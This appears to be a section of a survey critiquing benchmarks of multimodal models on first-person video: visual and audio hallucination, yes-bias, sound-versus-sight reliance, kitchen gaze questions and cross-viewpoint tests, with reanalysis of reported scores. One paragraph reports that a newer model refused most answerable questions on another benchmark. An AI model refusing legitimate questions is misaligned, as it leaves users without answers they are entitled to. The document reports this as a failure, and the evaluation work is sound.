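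VideoLLaMA2's low scores need an explanation other than a bias toward "yes". It got only 40.2% on hand actions, where always answering "yes" would give 50% because the guidelines require equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The team used a text-matching program to convert each reply into "yes" or "no", and it may have failed on replies that contained neither word. *MoHallBench* (2026), a later test of whether models invent movements, uses measures designed to account for biases such as favoring "yes".

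### Poor perception or a habit of agreeing?

Signal detection theory, a standard model from psychology, separates these two causes. It assumes that the viewer has some evidence that the event in each question happened, and says "yes" whenever the strength of that evidence exceeds a threshold. The strength follows one bell curve for events that happened and another, with a lower average, for events that did not. Poor perception corresponds to a large overlap between the curves, and a habit of agreeing corresponds to a low threshold.

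With curves of equal width, the distance between them, in standard deviations, is

d = z(t) − z(f),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For the invented model with t = 90% and f = 70%, d is 1.28 − 0.52, or 0.76. With the best possible threshold, halfway between the curves, such a model would score 65%. Removing its yes-bias would therefore raise its score by only five points, leaving it more than 20 points below people.

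A model with much better perception could also score 60%, but only with an extreme bias toward "yes". If it perceived the videos well enough to score 87% without a bias, it would have to say "yes" to about 80% of the false questions and 99.9% of the true ones. It would almost never wrongly answer "no", but Gemini did so in every yes-or-no task. The paper prints six of Gemini's failures on such questions, and in four of them Gemini denied something that had happened. In one, it said there was no frying pan in a video in which the person puts a mixture into one.

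The printed failures are not a random sample, and the values of t and f are unknown. Even so, a habit of agreeing probably does not explain most of the gap between Gemini and people on yes-or-no questions. The model often lacked good evidence about what had happened, either because it misread the frames or because it did not receive the relevant ones. Zamani and Ziaeetabar mention a related weakness, that changing a single verb or noun is enough to mislead even large models built for first-person video.

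The team's own analysis also points to perception. They sorted 1,000 wrong answers by hand and attributed 48.6% of Gemini's errors and 43.7% of MiniCPM's to it. The other categories were:

- logical errors, such as confusing "before" with "after" or inventing a motive
- procedural errors, such as leaving out steps
- spatial errors, such as giving a time when the question was "where"
- factual errors about details
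- refusals to answer.

This breakdown is weaker evidence than it seems, because a bare "yes" doesn't show whether the model misperceived the video or just agreed with the question. Longer replies are more informative. When asked how the person collected a nail, Gemini answered that they used a magnet to remove a small nail from a machine's fuel injector. The benchmark's labeled answer is that this did not happen. Gemini may have misread a real action or invented the details to fit the question.

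*PVFH-Bench* (2026), a later test with still images, uses a judge model to sort such failures. In one category, the model treats a real object as evidence of the absent one. In another, it cites no evidence and seems to assume that the object exists because the question mentions it. Sorting EgoIllusion failures this way would give a more direct estimate of how often models simply accept a premise. Changing the video can also help. *No Place to Hide* (Huang et al., 2026) pairs videos that have nearly the same background but differ in what the question is about, so a model that relies on the setting will get one of them wrong.

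### ECBench and the claim to be first

Seth and colleagues describe EgoIllusion as the first benchmark of hallucination in first-person video. Their paper does not cite *ECBench* (Dang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which appeared seven months earlier, in January 2025. *ECBench* has 4,324 questions on 386 indoor videos, and 534 of the questions test for hallucination.

The footage differs from EgoIllusion's. It comes from scans of real rooms, software agents moving through virtual homes, and the team's own recordings with a depth camera. It shows a scene from the viewpoint of a robot or a person walking through it, and usually doesn't show hands doing a task. The broader claim is wrong, though EgoIllusion may well be the first benchmark devoted entirely to hallucination in video from body-worn cameras.

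ECBench has two groups of hallucination questions. In one, the scene defies common sense, such as a toothbrush next to a stove. In the other, the user's question is faulty. It may mention a missing object, describe an object wrongly, or refer to "the chair" when there are two. One example is "Did I put my football under the desk or next to the sofa?" when the football is in neither place. The table shows scores in percent.

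| | Faulty question | Surprising scene |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no video | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o, 8 frames | 9.5 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o, 32 frames | 7.7 | 57.0 |
| People | 82.7 | 96.9 |

Giving GPT-4o more frames raised its score on surprising scenes by 11 points but did not improve its score on faulty questions. If poor perception were the main obstacle on those questions, the extra frames should have helped at least a little. This result is much better evidence of a tendency to agree than anything in EgoIllusion.

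The instructions may have strengthened that habit. Dang and colleagues told each model to answer in one word or one sentence, as concisely and accurately as possible, and did not mention that a question might be faulty. Such instructions discourage replies like "There are two chairs; which one do you mean?" GPT-4o scored zero on ambiguous references and 14.4% on missing objects, the type closest to EgoIllusion's false premises.

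The wording of the question probably matters as well. A model may correctly answer a question about whether something happened, such as "Did the person use a hat?", but still accept the false premise of a question that assumes it did, such as "Did I put my football under the desk or next to the sofa?" The second kind is the greater worry for a wearable assistant, because people who misremember will ask such questions in good faith.

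### How far to trust the numbers

The human results look less reliable than they are. Three people answered the questions, and their agreement, measured as a correlation, was only 0.58, where 1 is perfect. But people who make occasional independent mistakes will not agree perfectly. If each person is right with probability a, mistakes are equally common on true and false questions, and the set is balanced, the expected correlation between two people's yes-or-no answers is

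r = (2a − 1)².

At the human average on these questions, a = 0.873, the correlation r is 0.56, so the paper's figure is about what one should expect if it refers to such answers. Many errors in the answer key would probably have raised the correlation, because people would have agreed with each other against the key. In a separate check of 1,000 questions, agreement between expert reviewers was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both results suggest that the benchmark is usable but fairly noisy.

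Some questions are clearly faulty. For example, Gemini answered "no" to "Did the person climb on the bicycle and then recycle it?", which is listed as a failure because the marked answer is "yes". The writer presumably meant "ride" instead of "recycle", so Gemini may have answered the question as written correctly.

The paper's results are also inconsistent in several places. For example, Gemini's score on sounds is 52.5% in the main table but 58.3% in the text. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points, so 52.5% is compatible with guessing and 58.3% is not. The reported average of 59.4% fits the higher score better. The paper uses the 58.3% figure to argue that models do better at perception than at reasoning. With 52.5%, Gemini averages 59.0% on the three perception tasks and 58.0% on the three reasoning tasks, which is nearly the same.

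EgoIllusion lists GPT-4o's score on event order as 47.5% in the main table and 59.7% in a second table that sorts results by the method of making questions false. Every other model in the second table has the same score in both places, so one of GPT-4o's scores is probably a mistake. GPT-4o's five task scores average 59.9% with the lower figure and 62.4% with the higher one, but the paper reports 58.8%. Gemini averages 59.7% on the same five tasks, so its small reported lead over GPT-4o disappears with either figure. The paper names VideoLLaMA3 as the best open model, with 58.3%, although its table gives MiniCPM 58.9%.

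These errors don't change the main result, because every model in the table scores more than 25 points below people, a gap far larger than any of the discrepancies. But the errors do make the model ranking and most conclusions based on differences of a few points unreliable.

### No scores for current models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and the newest open models in the test date from early 2025. No developer seems to have published an EgoIllusion score for a 2026 model. In April 2026, Huang and colleagues still listed Gemini's 59.4% as the best result. Their survey also describes EgoIllusion as a test of whether models confuse different people, but none of the benchmark's six tasks measures this. *EgoVITA* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2025) cites EgoIllusion as evidence that models hallucinate, but tests its own first-person model on other benchmarks. *Exploring Audio Hallucination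 in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026) is one later paper that studies invented sounds separately.

Newer models may also make the opposite mistake and refuse questions they should answer. On SuperMemory-VQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused most of the answerable questions. This doesn't predict its score on EgoIllusion, where refusal is not a listed option, but it shows that a model can avoid accepting false premises by refusing too often. A test that asked only about things that did not happen would reward this, so it matters that EgoIllusion also asks about things that did.

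## EgoSound and EgoAVU: what models hear in first-person video

A worn camera often misses the event that a question is about because the wearer looks away or a hand covers the object, but the microphone still picks it up. If C, in the onion clip, turned to the fridge while the onion was frying, the pan would leave the frame, but the sizzling would still be audible and would fade if someone took the pan off the heat. The microphone also records events that are never in the frame, such as a phone ringing in the next room. Ego4D tests speech in separate tasks, but most first-person benchmarks only include questions about what is visible. EgoSound and EgoAVU, both from 2026, also include questions about sounds.

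### Hearing a sound or inferring it

A multimodal model that sees an onion in a hot pan can report sizzling without using the soundtrack, and it will usually be right. A correct answer about ordinary video therefore doesn't show that the model used the audio. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may get little information from the soundtrack, or it may detect the sound but still base its answer on the picture.

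Changing the input helps to separate these explanations. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer "What can you hear?"

| Input | Deaf model | Model that hears but follows the picture | Model that uses sound well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion clip, muted | Sizzling | Sizzling | Nothing |
| Sound of the onion clip alone | A guess | Sizzling | Sizzling |
| Onion clip with birdsong as its sound track | Sizzling | Sizzling | Birdsong |

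Muting a clip or swapping its sound reveals whether a model relies on sight. But a model that can't process sound gives the same answers in both tests as one that can but follows the picture, so only a test with sound alone can distinguish them.

Muting also has the drawback that silence can itself influence a model. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sound and video contributed to each word in the captions of nine models. For both versions of MiniCPM-o, replacing the sound with silence raised, on average, the score the model gave to its original words for sound events and their sources. A muted test of such a model therefore measures its reaction to silence as well as its use of the video.

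### EgoSound: seven types of question

*EgoSound* (2026), by Zhu, Fu and colleagues, has 7,315 open-ended questions about 900 videos. Of these, 260 come from Ego4D and 640 from EgoBlind, a collection that blind people recorded. The videos last from 5 seconds to 5 minutes and average 59 seconds.

Three models produced the questions. Qwen2.5-VL marked the moments when people handled objects or interacted with each other. Gemini 2.5 described the sounds around those moments, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into questions and answers. Human reviewers checked 350 of the questions and found 92.1% correct.

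GPT-4o also had to check each question against frames from the video and discard details that it couldn't verify. This weakens the benchmark as a test of hearing. No frame can confirm that a phone rang in another room, so the check favors sounds with a visible source, which a model can infer from sight.

The table gives reworded examples and scores in percent for people and three of the nine models, with GPT-5 as the judge model.

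| Type | Example | People | Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | EgoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character of a sound | What did turning the wooden frame sound like? | 95.6 | 55.0 | 34.1 | 21.2 |
| Counting | How often did the woman say "Come here"? | 82.5 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Timing | How long did the spoken instructions last? | 67.5 | 46.7 | 31.4 | 38.7 |
| Location | Where was the shopkeeper calling from? | 81.6 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
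| Source | What made the clinking sound? | 69.7 | 59.5 | 23.4 | 26.7 |
| Cause | Why did one player call the other stupid? | 95.2 | 73.3 | 55.3 | 41.9 |
| Sight and sound combined | What did the attendant do after the blanket rustled? | 90.5 | 54.5 | 42.6 | 28.9 |
| Average | | 83.9 | 56.7 | 39.8 | 34.3 |

Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, from 2025, had the best average. The team left out Gemini because Gemini had written the descriptions, and they tested no other proprietary model, so the results provide little information about the strongest current systems.

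The gap between people and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking is 41 points on questions about a sound's character but only 10 on questions about its source. People answered about 50 questions of each type, which gives a standard error of up to 7 points, so the 10-point gap could be due to chance. The pattern is consistent with the model relying a good deal on the picture, since a frame often shows which object made a noise but rarely whether the noise was sharp or muffled.

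Zhu and colleagues also ran the sound-only test on this model. Its average on the first three types in the table fell only from 50.3% to 44.3%. Its score fell by 24.9 points, to about 48%, on questions about causes, and by 28.1 points, to about 22%, on questions about location. So the model can use sound. It still answered almost half the questions about causes correctly without a picture, probably because people often say why they are doing something.

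However, it judged direction mostly from the picture, and even then it did poorly. In one clip, a man speaks from two meters straight ahead while both he and the camera are moving. The tested models placed him to the right, to the left or behind the camera. Models can be just as wrong about timing. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking reported that a spoken description ran from 0:05 to 0:28 in a 16-second video.

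The paper treats the first three types as dependent on sound alone, but it reports no test with the audio muted, so it is unclear how many of their answers a model could infer from the video.

EgoGPT, which had extra training on first-person video, scored below Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that such training does not by itself improve hearing. They may be right, but the two models also differ in other ways.

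### Digging tools and absent sounds

*Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* tests models on sounds that would suit a scene but are not in the recording. It comes from a team at Meta and the University of Maryland whose lead author, Ashish Seth, also led the work on EgoIllusion.

The paper opens with a clip that shows digging tools. When the researchers muted the clip and asked the model VideoLLaMA2 to describe the sounds, it reported digging. With the sound on, it reported digging and a barking dog, neither of which was audible. The digging must have come from the picture, since the model reported it even without sound. The dog apparently appeared only when the model received the sound track, so the model may have misidentified a sound. If so, the clip shows both over-reliance on the picture and poor sound recognition.

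To measure such errors, the team took 300 Ego4D clips, split their audio into 10-second segments and had Qwen2.5-Omni describe each segment. The language model Llama 3 then compared each description with the narrations for the same seconds. A sound counted as foreground if a narrated action or object explained it, as using a blender explains a mechanical noise. All other sounds, such as wind or music, counted as background.

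This method can misclassify sounds when the narrations have gaps. In the onion clip, C tips the onion into the pan at 0:27, and the next narrated action is at 0:41. The segment from 0:30 to 0:40 has sizzling throughout but no narration, so the method would count the sizzling as background even though C caused it.

Llama 3 then generated questions about real sounds and about plausible sounds that were absent, such as "Where is the hissing sound coming from?" for a kitchen where nobody is frying anything. People removed repetitive and badly worded questions, leaving 1,000, split between open-ended and yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

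| Sound in the question | Qwen2.5-Omni | VideoLLaMA2 | MiniCPM | ImageBind-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground, real | 56.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 28.5 |
| Foreground, absent | 27.3 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 21.2 |
| Background, real | 63.4 | 52.6 | 41.7 | 44.5 |
| Background, absent | 39.5 | 30.4 | 29.6 | 20.5 |

If half the questions in each row are yes-or-no and guesses on the rest always fail, guessing scores 25%. No model clearly beat that score on absent foreground sounds. Qwen2.5-Omni's lead is hard to interpret because the answer key relies on descriptions that Qwen2.5-Omni wrote. If the model missed a real sound, the key could list that sound as absent.

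The paper notes that models did better on background sounds and concludes that they use visual cues instead of listening when asked about foreground sounds. That could explain the errors on absent sounds, which the scene suggests. It doesn't explain the results for real sounds, because seeing a blender should make it easier to name the source of a mechanical noise. The wording of the questions is a more likely reason. Questions about real foreground sounds ask for the source, while those about real background sounds ask the model to confirm that the sound is there, which is easier for a model that tends to answer "yes".

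That habit may also explain some of the invented sounds. When asked where the music was coming from in a video without music, VideoLLaMA2 named the person's handbag. A handbag doesn't usually suggest music, so the model probably got the idea of music from the question.

*DAVE* (Radevski, Popordanoska and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of this because it adds sounds unrelated to the scene, such as sirens and barking, to clips from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. Models had to say what the person was doing when the sound occurred. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for people. On the same kind of question about clips with no added sound, where the right choice was "none of the above", Gemini scored 8.5% and people scored 79.5%. Nothing in a kitchen suggests a siren, so reliance on sight can't explain the 8.5%. The model most likely accepted the false premise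 that the sound was there. A low score on questions about absent sounds therefore doesn't measure visual bias alone.

### How EgoAVU joins sight and sound

Ego4D's narrations record what C does but rarely how it sounds, so they are a poor source of training data for hearing. Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAVU*, built a system that adds the missing information. For the onion clip, it would work roughly like this:

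1. Qwen2.5-VL lists the objects in the middle frame, such as a pan, an onion and a kettle.
2. Qwen2.5-Omni describes the video without its sound, then the sound without the video. The second description mentions sizzling.
3. A program measures how varied the vocabulary of the descriptions is and drops the most repetitive quarter of the videos.
4. A Llama model sorts the details into a graph of objects that C touches, objects that are only in view, sounds with a known source and other sounds. It links the sizzling to C tipping the onion into the pan.
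5. The Llama model writes a joint narration, such as "C tipped the onion into the pan, which began to sizzle", and then questions based on it.

The graph made the narrations more accurate. In a check of 200 clips, 82 narrations had errors when the Llama model wrote them directly from the descriptions, compared with 21 when it used the graph.

The system describes sound and video separately because the models did badly when given both. On another 200 clips, the team compared captions made from sound or video alone with captions made from both. Qwen2.5-Omni's joint captions omitted or got wrong 54.3% of the sounds it had reported from the sound alone, but only 25.4% of what it had reported from the video alone. For MiniCPM-o, the figures were 68.2% and 31.2%.

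This is the most direct evidence in these studies that sight dominates sound in first-person video. Some of the lost sounds may have been mistakes in the sound-only captions. Any joint caption also has to leave things out, but that should affect visual details too, and the models lost sounds at more than twice the rate.

The resulting training set has about 3 million questions on 9,000 videos, and the test set has 3,000 questions on 900 videos that average four minutes. Annotators reviewed every test question and corrected 1,524, just over half. Annotators did not review the training questions, so a large share probably have similar faults.

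### What the 113% gain means

The team tested seven models, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the new training set. The table shows its scores before and after fine-tuning. A judge model rated answers on the first three tasks from 1 to 5.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linking sounds to their sources | 1.50 | 3.20 |
| Narrating a segment | 1.99 | 2.63 |
| Narrating the whole video | 2.37 | 2.66 |
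| Order of events, four options | 53.2% | 67.8% |
| Whether something occurred, yes or no | 42.7% | 60.1% |

The headline gain of 113% is relative and comes from the first row, where (3.20 − 1.50)/1.50 = 1.13. The percentage means little because the scale starts at 1, not 0. The judge's instructions define 1 as incorrect, 2 as largely incorrect and 3 as partially correct. Fine-tuning thus improved the average answer substantially, from mostly wrong to partly right.

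On questions about the order of events, accuracy rose most where the answer was a sound, from 36.2% to 53.2%. It was still lower than accuracy for actions, which rose from 43.5% to 55.3%, and for objects, which rose from 64.7% to 69.8%.

The yes-or-no results are less convincing. Before fine-tuning, all seven models scored between 20% and 43% on a task where guessing should give 50%. Perhaps the scoring program couldn't interpret many replies, or perhaps most of the correct answers are "no", in which case a model could gain a lot just by learning to say "no" more often.

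Qwen2.5-Omni generated the sound descriptions behind the training data, so it was largely learning from its own output and can't have learned to recognize many new sounds. More likely, it learned the expected style of answer and how to report sounds when video is present that it could already recognize from the audio alone. This also suggests that its main problem was that it relied too much on the visuals.

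### When sight and sound conflict

Experiments with swapped sound on general video suggest the same thing. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, gave a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni 500 videos, half of them with sound from another video. A judge model rated how faithfully its captions described the sounds, scoring them 60% with the original sound and 23% with swapped sound.

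The team then translated the model's internal representations of the sound into words, and these covered 61.4% of the sounds. Much of this information did not reach the caption. When the team blocked the caption's access to the video in the model's later layers, its descriptions of the swapped sounds improved markedly. With the original sound, blocking access to the audio made the descriptions only about 10% worse, so the model had been inferring many of the sounds it described.

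*Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind. A model's accuracy on questions about sounds fell from 76.8% to 74.0% as it was given more frames.

Models differ in how much they favor sight. Cascone and colleagues also swapped sound tracks and counted which events the captions mentioned. Of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's 50 captions, 21 mentioned only the event in the picture, 3 only the one in the sound, and 23 both. The larger version of video-SALMONN 2 Pro mentioned the sound event in 3 of 50 captions. Ola-7B slightly favored sound, with 17 of 46 captions mentioning only the sound event and 13 only the visible one.

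The evidence for first-person video is less complete. Zhu and colleagues ran a sound-only test on one model, and Seth and colleagues compared single and joint inputs on 200 clips. EgoIllusion's small paired test added sounds to clips, as did Radevski and colleagues, who kept the original track underneath. When Radevski's team muted the clips, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 50.9% to 37.1%. They suspect it stayed above chance, about 22%, because they had added sounds only to longer actions, which made a long action a good guess. None of these teams tested one model on the same first-person questions with the sound muted, played alone and fully replaced, so nobody knows what share of the errors comes from failing to hear the sound and what share from relying too much on the picture.

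### Whether the gains carry over

Seth and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on five other benchmarks. The version in which they trained only a small set of added parameters did best on most of them, and the table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| EgoTempo | 16.3 | 20.8 |
| EgoIllusion | 56.3 | 60.4 |
| EgoSchema | 67.4 | 67.3 |
| VideoMME | 73.0 | 72.4 |
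| AVQA | 89.4 | 89.7 |

The 28% gain that the paper reports on EgoTempo is again relative, and amounts to 23 more correct answers out of 500. The gain on EgoIllusion is similar in percentage points but more certain, because that benchmark has 8,000 questions. The training did little or no harm to results on other benchmarks.

None of these results shows that better use of sound carries over to other benchmarks. EgoTempo's questions are about visible actions and objects, and only an eighth of EgoIllusion's are about sounds. AVQA does include questions about sound, but Radevski and colleagues found that models score about as well on it with the sound removed. The improvement on EgoTempo and EgoIllusion may come from training on Ego4D footage, which both benchmarks use, or from more careful descriptions of actions.

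Testing models on videos with swapped sound would be stricter, and such videos can also be used for training. Baid and colleagues used videos whose sound and picture didn't match to train models to prefer a description of the actual sound over one of the picture, so guessing from sight led to the wrong answer. They report that three models then invented fewer sounds, though on general rather than first-person video. EgoAVU's training videos keep their original sound, so a model can still learn to get many answers right from the picture.

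## HD-EPIC and EgoCross: fine detail in kitchens and transfer to other settings

Most questions in first-person benchmarks could also be asked about footage from a fixed camera. A camera on the kitchen wall would also show that C chopped the onion before turning the burner down, and its microphone would pick up the sizzling. A low score may therefore reflect a general weakness with video rather than a problem with footage from worn cameras. HD-EPIC, the collection of kitchen recordings that Minerva-Ego also uses, includes some questions that depend on the wearer's viewpoint. Other researchers have shown models the same events from worn and fixed cameras. EgoCross uses first-person footage from operating rooms, ski slopes and other places unlike the homes that dominate Ego4D.

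### Questions that depend on the wearer

A first-person test can ask about things that an outside camera shows poorly or not at all:

- where the wearer is looking
- where things are relative to the wearer's body, such as a fridge behind them and to the left
- what the wearer's hands are about to do.

In first-person video, a model has to infer where the camera wearer is looking, such as at a fridge, from how the camera moves and what is near the middle of the frame. Video from an outside camera would show the person's head. EgoTempo's spatial questions, by contrast, concern where objects are in the scene, which any camera with a clear view would show.

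Annotators can't reliably judge by eye where a camera wearer is looking, so HD-EPIC's answers rely on measurements from camera glasses that track the wearer's eyes and record the glasses' position.

### Nine kitchens in detail

For *HD-EPIC* (Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues, 2025), nine people put on Project Aria glasses whenever they entered their own kitchen, for at least three days in a row. They recorded 41.3 hours of unscripted video and prepared 69 recipes. They then watched their recordings and described each action aloud, including how and why they did it. The team marked the start and end of all 59,454 actions, which last two seconds on average.

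The team also built a 3D copy of each kitchen, with an average of 46 labeled fixtures such as drawers, counters and the fridge. Annotators marked about 20,000 object movements, and software placed the objects in the 3D copy. The team could then use the eye tracking to tell when a wearer first looked at something they later picked up. Perrett and colleagues excluded 29% of pickups, for instance because the object was off screen. In 95% of the rest, they found that the wearer had looked at the object before picking it up, on average four seconds earlier.

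A program turned the annotations into 26,650 five-option questions of 30 types. The wrong options are mostly real answers to similar questions. The paper says the team avoided language models for this, although its appendix describes using them for the names of recipes and ingredients.

The questions about why the wearer did something are unusually good. The right answer is the reason the wearer gave, so no annotator had to guess it. At least two of the wrong options are reasons participants gave for the same action on other occasions, so a model that always picks a typical reason will do poorly, as it would on the paired clips of C lifting the pan.

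Only three of the 30 types clearly depend on the wearer's viewpoint:

- *Gaze.* The wearer looks at a large fixture for at least half a second, and the model has to name it. The wrong options are other fixtures in view.
- *Next object.* A ten-second clip ends 0.3 seconds after the wearer's eyes reach the object they will pick up next. The wrong options are other objects that moved within a two-minute stretch.
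- *Direction.* The model has to say where a fixture is relative to the wearer's line of sight, as an hour on a clock face. The wrong options are at least two hours off.

These types make up about 2,500 questions, or 9% of the total. The seven categories count equally toward the overall score, so these types determine about 18% of it. Even on HD-EPIC, most of the score comes from questions about recipes, actions and objects that a well-placed outside camera could also have filmed.

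### What people and models scored

The table shows scores in percent. Perrett's team tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with the question alone, with the video, and with the participants' own narrations in place of the video. The fourth column shows the score for *EgoAdapt* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an entry in the 2026 HD-EPIC challenge.

| Category | Gemini, text only | Gemini, video | Gemini, narrations | EgoAdapt, 2026 | People |
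|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 38.0 | 60.5 | 82.6 | 88.0 | 96.7 |
| Ingredients | 26.8 | 46.2 | 57.5 | 68.2 | 96.7 |
| Nutrition | 30.0 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 71.7 | 85.0 |
| Actions | 22.1 | 39.6 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 92.5 |
| 3D position | 21.5 | 32.5 | 47.6 | 64.9 | 93.8 |
| Object movement | 27.7 | 20.8 | 38.5 | 61.6 | 92.7 |
| Gaze and next object | 20.5 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 52.2 | 75.0 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 90.3 |

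After correction for guessing, Gemini averaged 22% with video, EgoAdapt 59% and people 88%. Gemini did worse on object movement with the video than without it.

Replacing the video with narrations improved scores in every category, but by only 0.3 points on questions about gaze and the next object. The narrations describe what people did but seldom where they looked, so that information has to come from the video. The comparison is unfair to video on the action questions, because their answers come from the same narrations.

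The human score of 75% for gaze and the next object is a rough estimate. Three people answered 20 questions of each type, so the score is based on 40 questions and has a 95% interval from about 62% to 88%. These questions are evidently hard for people too, since where someone looks doesn't always show what they intend to do.

*Optimizing Multimodal LLMs for Egocentric Video Understanding* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a report on an entry to the 2025 challenge, lists scores for every question type. Seven systems scored between 11.1% and 20.8% on questions about the next object, compared with 20% for chance. Perrett and colleagues noticed that models tend to pick an object that moved recently. The wrong options are all objects that moved around that time, so this tendency would explain scores below chance. The same systems did much better on gaze questions, at 30.0% to 51.4%, but a model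 can probably get many of those right by naming whatever is nearest the middle of the frame. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 43.2% on questions about the wearer's reasons, well above its text-only average for action questions.

The seven systems scored between 18.8% and 34.2% on direction. The challenge entry scored highest, but it received a single image for these questions and so had to guess the position of anything outside the frame. *Never Look Back* (2026) instead gave GPT-5.4 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B a memory of where objects are in 3D. Both models scored below 17% on direction without this memory, but with it one reached 52.6% and the other 56.0%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be building a map of the room from the video, because the models could often work out the direction once they had one.

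HD-EPIC's 3D data also supports questions about objects the wearer can no longer see. *Long Time No See* (2026) does this by checking whether each object at rest is within the camera's view and whether part of the kitchen blocks it. In a check of 4,102 of the resulting labels, 83.5% were correct, so the answers need some manual review.

### How challenge entries raised the score

Yang's team raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 33.5% to 41.6%. Removing the clearer wording of questions and options lowered the score by 3.5 points. Removing both the extra training on kitchen videos and a procedure that first extracts or summarizes the relevant part of a recording lowered it by 4.1 points. The team estimated that the procedure alone added about 3 points, which leaves roughly 1 for the training. Cleaning up the replies and taking a vote over five phrasings of each question added 1.6 points. Putting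 each option on its own line had raised accuracy by 2.4 points.

EgoAdapt makes a much larger advance, reaching 67.2% without training the model. It uses Qwen3-VL-8B with separate instructions and frame rates for each category. It also scores every option instead of asking the model for a letter. If the top two scores are close, it repeats the question five times with the options in a different order and takes the majority answer. For some categories it adds a simpler question, such as whether an object changed places.

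Without this last round of checks, the score was 57.2%. The checks raised the result on 3D position from 41.4% to 64.9%, which is surprising because shuffling the options adds no information about the video. Position bias may explain part of the gain, since Perrett and colleagues had found that some models favor a particular letter, as Llama 3.2 does with B. The paper gives no score for Qwen3-VL-8B without the added steps, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from the newer model.

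*EgoAdapt* reports a single combined score of 52.2% for gaze and the next object. If it still scored at chance on the next object, it would need 84% on gaze, so it has probably improved on both. *Leveraging Gaze and Set-of-Mark in VLLMs for Human-Object Interaction Anticipation* (2026) addresses next-object prediction more directly by giving the model the recorded gaze.

### The same events from two cameras

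*EgoExo-Con* (Jung, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is the best controlled comparison of viewpoints. It uses 1,148 pairs of synchronized videos, one from a worn camera and one from an outside camera. Its 2,269 event descriptions cover housework and skilled tasks such as repairing a bicycle. GPT-4o rewrote descriptions that were unclear from one of the views, and people then confirmed that each event was recognizable from both.

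Models had to determine whether an event happens in a given stretch of video and find its start and end. A predicted window counted as correct at a tIoU threshold of 0.5, the stricter of the two used in Ego4D. The table shows percentage scores on about 30% of the benchmark. "Both" means the answer was right for both videos in a pair.

| | Yes or no: outside | Yes or no: worn | Yes or no: both | Window: outside | Window: worn | Window: both |
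|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.1 | 91.3 | 89.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4 | 70.1 | 52.3 | 42.0 | 45.9 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 32.8 | 20.1 |

The worn camera made almost no difference to the scores. The largest gap was Gemini's, which scored four points higher on first-person windows, and this could be due to chance. For everyday events visible from both viewpoints, first-person video appears to be no harder than other video, and models are far behind people on both. This is good evidence that much of what first-person benchmarks measure is general video understanding.

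The average hides differences between activities. Most models did better with the outside camera on one of the three source datasets and with the worn camera on another. Jung and colleagues suggest that a worn camera improves performance when the wearer works in one place, because it shows the hands clearly, and reduces it when the wearer walks around.

The columns for both views are harder to interpret. If Gemini's yes-or-no answers for the two views were independent, it would get both right 0.704 × 0.701, or 49%, of the time. It got both right 52.3% of the time, so success from one camera only weakly predicted success from the other. Jung and colleagues attribute this to cues specific to each view. But unstable answers would produce the same pattern, and asking the model about the same video twice would help separate the two explanations.

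GPT-5 was far more consistent than independent answers would be (52.5% against 37%), but that doesn't necessarily show better understanding. A model that always says "yes" scores 50% in all three yes-or-no columns. The paper uses this strategy as its "random" baseline, although real coin flips would get both answers right only 25% of the time.

EgoExo-Con deliberately excludes anything that only one camera can show. *EgoExoMem* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes it, in a set of 2,600 four-option questions about synchronized videos. Given the same total number of frames, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52.2% with the worn camera, 49.5% with the outside camera and 55.3% with both. It was better at locating a person at a given moment with the outside camera (72.2% against 62.5%), and better at identifying the state of an object, such as whole or sliced, with the worn camera (56.4% against 48.8%).

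On questions about where something was relative to the wearer, Gemini scored 38.9% with video from the worn camera and 34.6% with video from the outside one. All four models tested did slightly better with the worn camera on these questions. But the builders had filtered the questions only until GPT-4o scored below 45% on each type without video, so a model might score 39% with little help from either video. *EgoExoBench* (2025), which has more than 7,300 questions about paired recordings, found that the models are also poor at relating the two views to each other.

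### EgoCross: surgery, circuit boards, skiing and cats

*EgoCross* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on different activities, whereas these comparisons change only the camera. It has 957 questions about 798 short clips from four fields, which the paper calls domains. The table shows the multiple-choice scores, in percent, of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models tested. Random guessing would score 25%.

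| Domain | Questions | All | Identifying | Locating | Predicting | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 283 | 61.5 | 71 | 56 | 79 | 34 |
| Circuit-board repair | 245 | 37.6 | 39 | 64 | 30 | 16 |
| Extreme sports | 246 | 43.9 | 63 | 29 | 27 | – |
| Animals | 183 | 68.9 | 79 | 52 | – | – |

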